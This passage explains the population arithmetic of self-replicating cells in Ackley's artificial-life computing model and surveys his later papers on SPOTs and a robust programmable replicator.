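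Reproduction can sustain a population by replacing dead cells. If the risk of death is constant, a cell's average lifetime is about 1.44 times its median lifetime, m. A cell that makes one copy every T AEPS therefore leaves about 1.44m/T copies on average before it dies, and a population can last only if that number is at least one. If copying took five times C211's median survival time, a cell as fragile as C211 would leave about 0.3 copies, and its line would soon die out. A cell that lasted ten times as long would leave about 2.9, and its line would grow until it ran out of space.

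Ackley's next ALIFE paper was the three-page *Best-effort computing with SPOTs and Spatial Threads* (Ackley 2020). He later produced a self-replicating cell, and in 2023 he presented *A robust programmable replicator for an indefinitely scalable machine* at ALIFE. Moreno and colleagues cite it in their 2026 work on the wafer-scale chip. A programmable replicator could pass a useful program to its copies, so the program would outlive any one cell. A population spread over several tiles could also survive the loss of a tile.
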